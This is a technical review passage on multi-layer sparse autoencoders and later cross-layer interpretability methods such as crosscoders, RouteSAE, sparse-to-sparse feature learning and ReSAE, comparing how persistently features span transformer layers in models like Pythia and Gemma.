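TopK can make a latent inactive at one layer even when its value hasn't changed from the layer before. Suppose a latent has a value of 3 at both layer 3 and layer 4 but ranks 30th at layer 3 and 35th at layer 4. With $k = 32$, TopK keeps the value at layer 3 and sets the one at layer 4 to zero. The single-token variance is then 0, although it would have been 0.25 without the cutoff. Comparing the values before TopK across layers, without retraining, would show how often this happens. The researchers varied $k$ but trained a new dictionary for each setting, so those results don't isolate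 the effect of the cutoff.

Training each layer's vectors as separate examples also makes it harder to find what Lawson et al. call cross-layer superposition, where a model encodes one concept through simultaneous activity at several layers. An MLSAE could represent such a concept with a different latent at each layer, and each latent would look like a single-layer feature. Lawson et al. concede that joining the layers into one input might suit this case better.

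Lawson and colleagues also don't report repeated training runs from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained this way on the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, so many individual MLSAE latents might not recur in a second run. Averages such as the variance ratios could be much more stable, but Lawson and colleagues don't measure this.

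Perhaps the most important omission is that Lawson et al. report neither ratings of how interpretable the MLSAE latents are nor experiments that change one latent's value and observe the effect on the model's output. The added-loss test replaces the whole activation vector, so it doesn't show what any single latent does. Marks and colleagues estimated the causal effect of individual features in their single-layer SAEs. They also asked people, mostly recruited from a community of machine-learning researchers interested in alignment, to rate how interpretable the features were. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 out of 100, compared with 32.6 for neurons. The features with the largest estimated effects in one classification task averaged 81.5.

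For the MLSAE, such ratings would be most useful if people judged each latent separately at each layer. A latent might be active on medical terms at layer 2 and on closing brackets at layer 5. Its wide pooled spread would then come from using one direction for two purposes, rather than from one feature appearing at different layers. This is plausible because all layers share a limited set of latents, which can lead training to reuse them.

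Automated ratings may not settle the matter because, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), they fail to separate trained models from models with random weights. An MLSAE trained on a random-weight copy of Pythia would also be a useful control for the main result. The copy adds up layer outputs in the same way but has learned no features, so any single-layer activity there would have to come from the architecture, the input text or the autoencoder.

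## What later methods found about features that span layers

### Joining the layers into one input

Lawson and colleagues first tried joining a token's vectors from all layers into one input, but dropped that design. For Pythia-70m, it gives one input of 3,072 numbers per token instead of six inputs of 512. They call this design "feature-stacked" and the published one "data-stacked".

A feature-stacked autoencoder hides how a latent's activity changes from layer to layer, and it is also awkward to test. Its latents depend on the vectors from every layer, so one can't compute them partway through a run of the model to replace the vector at layer 2. Lawson and colleagues also doubted that a single code should describe both early and late vectors, since attention changes so much of what a token's vector contains.

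The argument for joining the layers is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly encode one concept. Lawson et al. take the idea from 2024 work at Anthropic by Chris Olah and by Adly Templeton and colleagues. Suppose that layers 3, 4 and 5 each add evidence that a passage is legal text, and that their updates $u_3$, $u_4$ and $u_5$ have equal length and are at right angles to one another. The evidence then points along $u_3$ after layer 3 and along $u_3+u_4+u_5$ after layer 5. The cosine similarity between these directions is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, so an MLSAE would probably split the concept between latents.

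Researchers at Anthropic took the joint route in October 2024, seven weeks after the first version of the MLSAE paper. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder in what they called a preliminary research update. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) distinguishes causal crosscoders, which predict later layers from earlier ones, from acausal crosscoders, which rebuild the same layers that they read. An acausal crosscoder computes

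$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x_\ell + b\Big)\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,z + b_\ell$$

or uses a close relative of TopK. Summing the outputs of separate encoders is the same as applying one large encoder to the concatenated vector, so this is in effect the feature-stacked design.

Each crosscoder latent has a separate decoder vector for every layer, so its direction can rotate with depth, and one latent is enough for the legal-text example. But the latent has only one value per token, so its contributions to the different layers keep the same proportions on every token. If a feature appears at layer 1 on one token and at layer 4 on another, the crosscoder needs two latents for it. A crosscoder can show which layers a latent draws on, but it can't show a latent moving between layers, as the MLSAE can.

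### How many layers a crosscoder latent depends on

To check whether crosscoder latents span several layers, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, compared the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors. They used crosscoders with 16,384 latents, trained on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4b and Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they divided the sum of its eight decoder lengths by the largest. The result is 1 if all the weight is at one layer and 8 if every layer has the same weight. In Pythia-410m, the average was above 7.

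They then measured which layers determine the latent's value. They set one layer's input to zero, left the other seven unchanged, and recorded the relative change $S_{j,\ell}$ in latent $j$, averaged over tokens. From this they calculated what they call functional coherence:

$$c_j = \frac{\sum_\ell S_{j,\ell}}{\max_\ell S_{j,\ell}}$$

The average was only about 2, so Demou and colleagues concluded that a typical latent depends on one or two layers.

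A latent can also score 2 if it depends mainly on one layer and slightly on all the others. If zeroing one layer changes the latent by 70% and zeroing any of the other seven changes it by 10%, the score is $(0.7 + 0.7)/0.7 = 2$. The score can be unreliable when a latent starts out inactive, because Demou et al. divide each change by the latent's original value plus $10^{-8}$. If zeroing a layer then activates the latent on a token, that token counts as a change by a factor of millions, and a few such tokens could determine the score unless the average excludes them.

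Both scores can be informative, although Demou and colleagues regard the evenly spread decoder lengths as misleading. A latent can take its value from one layer and still help to rebuild the other seven if what it detects at that layer predicts something at the others. A persistent feature would have this effect. Once the encoder has read the feature at one layer, reading it again at the next adds little information. A feature that reliably triggers different features in later layers would produce the same scores, so the scores alone don't establish persistence.

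Demou et al. made two changes to get latents that draw on more layers. They built the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared components, so that an update for one layer also affects the others. They also zeroed each layer's input at random during training, with 5% probability, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct every layer. A latent that relies on one layer then fails whenever that layer is zeroed. Neither change raised functional coherence by itself, but together they doubled it to about 4. In Pythia-410m, increasing the probability of zeroing from 0 to 10% doubled the coherence and increased the reconstruction error by only about 5%.

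The small drop in performance suggests that much of the same information is available at several layers, and that latents can use it when training encourages this. This makes it more plausible that the model still carries a feature at layers where its MLSAE latent is inactive.

Latents that draw on more layers are not necessarily more useful. Demou and colleagues tested how well the single best latent performed on each of six text classification tasks. In Pythia-410m, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47.4 for the standard crosscoder and 65.0 for single-layer SAEs. The new design scored 74.3 without masking, when the functional coherence of its latents was still about 2, and 68.1 with masking.

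Individual examples look more favourable to wide latents. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, compared with 1.0 for a digit detector. GPT-4o-mini judged 1,324 latents to have a clear shared meaning in the masked version for Pythia-410m, compared with 128 in the standard crosscoder. But Demou et al. did not report this count for the unmasked version, so the gain may come from the shared components rather than the wider span.

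Demou and colleagues cite Lawson et al., together with *Mechanistic Permutability*, as evidence that features are active with near-identical directions across many consecutive layers. This description fits the pooled MLSAE result much better than the single-token result. The MLSAE's feature directions are identical across layers by construction, because all layers share one decoder.

### Sharing one encoder between layers

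Other researchers kept the idea of a shared dictionary but changed how it receives the layers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, added a router that selects one layer for each token. The router adds up the token's activation vectors and turns the sum into a probability for each layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_{\text{router}}\sum_\ell x_\ell\Big)$$

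RouteSAE takes the vector from the layer its router rates most probable, multiplies it by that probability, and sends the result to a shared TopK SAE. Shi et al. trained RouteSAE on the middle half of the layers of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. With 64 active latents, they found 22.5% more interpretable features than with baseline SAEs, and GPT-4o's interpretability ratings were 22.3% higher. GPT-4o rated only 100 latents per autoencoder, and Shi et al. describe the ratings as indicative.

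They also tried random routing, which gives every layer equal weight. This baseline is close to an MLSAE that receives one randomly chosen layer per token, so it offers some evidence about how interpretable such latents are, which Lawson and colleagues left open. Its interpretability ratings were higher than those of the single-layer SAEs and the crosscoder, but lower than RouteSAE's. At some settings, it produced more interpretable features than RouteSAE. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from training on several layers rather than from what the router learns.

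When Shi and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the model, random routing changed the model's predictions more than either RouteSAE or a TopK SAE trained on one layer. RouteSAE changed them least, but it chose which layer to replace for each token, while the single-layer SAE always replaced the same one. Some of RouteSAE's advantage may come from choosing layers where a replacement has little effect on the predictions.

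RouteSAE produced good latents from one layer per token, but this doesn't support the single-token result. The router makes one choice for the whole token, whereas different MLSAE latents can be active at different layers on the same token. RouteSAE also encodes only the chosen layer, so it can't show whether a latent would have stayed active at another. Shi et al. say their method is not yet optimised for finding cross-layer features.

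A less favourable result for sharing comes from Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. One of their baselines uses the same encoder at every layer but a separate decoder for each. They compared it with other designs on four measures:

- The top-5 share takes the links from a latent's decoder vector to the next layer's encoder, and gives the proportion of their total strength that belongs to the five strongest.
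- $R^2$ measures how well the latents' values before TopK at one layer predict those at the next.
- Output divergence measures how far the model's predictions move when a reconstruction replaces one layer's vector.
- Causal importance measures how much further they move when the researchers also delete the most active latents.

For Pythia-160m, the results were:

| Design | Top-5 share | $R^2$ | Output divergence | Causal importance |
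|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.195 | 0.287 | 0.097 | 0.070 |
| TopK SAE | 0.245 | 0.309 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Shared encoder | 0.172 | 0.259 | 0.105 | 0.062 |
| Crosscoder | 0.333 | 0.383 | 0.069 | 0.142 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.488 | 0.534 | 0.051 | 0.168 |

Lower is better for output divergence, and higher is better for the other three measures. The shared encoder came last on all four. Kaneko and colleagues say this is because the encoder has to compromise between layers with different requirements, which is consistent with the representation drift that Lawson et al. inferred.

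The comparison doesn't apply directly to the MLSAE, which also shares its decoder. With Kaneko et al.'s settings, the shared encoder has 12,288 latents for Pythia-160m, a quarter of the 49,152 in the MLSAE, so each latent has to serve more purposes. The top-5 share also doesn't measure which latents the strongest links lead to. If features persisted in a shared encoder, each latent should link most strongly to itself at the next layer, but Kaneko et al. don't report whether that happens.

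### Predicting one layer from another

The sparse-to-sparse method in the last row of the table gives each layer its own encoder and decoder, and trains each layer's latents to predict the next layer's. Kaneko and colleagues first train each layer to predict the next layer's activation vector, with 64 active latents. They then work backwards from the output with 32 active latents. At each step they decode the latents into a predicted vector for the next layer, pass it through that layer's fixed encoder, and compare the result with the latents that the real vector produces.

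The method can follow a feature even when its direction changes. In GPT-2 large, a layer 14 latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", had a clear successor at each layer up to 17. A latent for reported speech split into one for the content and one for the attribution, and a latent for local syntax gradually lost its successor. In a small test with 50 pairs, a language model judged that a latent and its strongest successor represented the same concept in 72% of cases, compared with 2% for random pairs.

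Such chains may be examples of the rotating features that an MLSAE would divide among several latents. But the sparse-to-sparse method trains latents to have successors, so we can't use it to measure how often latents would have successors without that training. Kaneko et al. acknowledge that their correspondence measures partly overlap with the training objective.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, used the predictable part of a layer in the opposite way, by removing it. For each pair of successive selected layers, they fitted a matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ and trained the later SAE only on what these fail to predict:

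$$r = x_{\text{later}} - (A\,x_{\text{earlier}} + c)$$

They add the prediction back to rebuild the later vector. Using layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4b, they found that the maps explain much of the variance in the later vectors. A linear map can therefore still recover a lot of information several layers later, even if no single direction keeps its meaning.

These maps are affine, like the tuned lens, but Poduval and colleagues fitted them to the activation vectors instead of the model's final predictions. This makes them a more natural way than the tuned lens to relax the MLSAE's assumption that layers share a basis. One could apply such maps and then train a single dictionary on all the layers, but they trained a separate SAE for each layer.

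Their SAEs reconstructed 78–86% of the variance in Pythia-1.4b, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs, yet they often preserved the model's behaviour better. With 320 active latents per layer and clean inputs to each SAE, replacing all four layers raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398, a smaller increase than with ordinary SAEs. When each replacement affected the input to the next SAE, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents and worse with 160 or more. In Gemma 2 9B, the new method roughly halved the added loss in this sequential test, from 1.59–2.37 to 0.74–1.09. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs were usually better at removing a misleading cue without damaging useful information, so taking out the predictable part has drawbacks.

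These maps explain more variance than Kaneko et al. found for ordinary SAEs, where $R^2$ was about 0.3 even between adjacent layers. The two studies use different models, but they also weight directions differently. Poduval et al. count each direction in proportion to its variance, while Kaneko et al. standardise the latents' values so that every latent counts equally. A few high-variance directions could be easy to predict while most of the directions that latents read are not. High predictability of the whole vector is therefore only weak evidence that individual features persist.

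### Matching directions between layers

Studies that match separately trained dictionaries seem to find much more persistence than Lawson and colleagues did. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared decoder vectors between adjacent layers and counted a latent as transformed if it had no counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. They found that 87% of the latents in GPT-2 small and 83% of those in Gemma 2 2B were transformed between layers 0 and 1. Between layers 1 and 2, the figures fell to 16% and 52%. In later layers, 60–70% of the GPT-2 latents persisted, and fewer than 5% of the Gemma latents were transformed.

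The threshold is loose. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.3 are about 73 degrees apart, and Paulo and Belrose required 0.7 when they compared SAEs. Cho and colleagues also measured how well the 50 main dimensions of each layer's decoder vectors align between neighbouring layers, with 1 for identical subspaces. The later layers averaged 0.92 in GPT-2 but only 0.51 in Gemma, even though Gemma had more matches. The Gemma SAEs come from the Gemma Scope collection, and their shared random seed may have made matching easier.

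The closest matches seem to be meaningful. Cho et al. compared automatically generated descriptions of the paired latents and found that pairs with very similar directions also had similar descriptions (a similarity of 0.68, against 0.16 for weakly matched pairs). Many of these close pairs represent names, such as "Cruz" or "Matt", at both layer 5 and layer 6 of GPT-2.

Even a perfect match doesn't mean that both latents are active on the same token, because the decoder vector doesn't determine when a latent is active. For example, a latent for "Matt" might be active on the name at layer 5, while a latent with the same direction might be active at layer 6 on a later "he", after attention has brought in information about who "he" is. The direction would appear at both layers, but on different tokens. The MLSAE is the extreme case, because each latent matches itself perfectly at every layer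 but still tends to be active across only a narrow range of layers on any one token.

Cho and colleagues also provide some causal evidence. They took latents that respond to a single word, subtracted each one's contribution at one layer, and checked whether the prediction read from later layers changed. With the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, this had a detectable effect on at least one later layer for 25 of the 26 layers, which is the maximum because no layer follows the last. With SAEs from a different collection for Llama 3.1 8B, it did so for only 10 of 32. A latent's contribution can therefore matter after the layer where the SAE detects it, but how often an effect was found differed greatly between the two models and their SAE collections.

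A direct test of persistence would count how often both latents in each matched pair are active on the same token. If each latent is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample, an overlap of 900 would mean that the feature usually lasts from one layer to the next, while an overlap of 10 would mean that the model mostly reuses the direction on different tokens. Cho et al. compare only directions, so their persistence figures would be the same in both cases.
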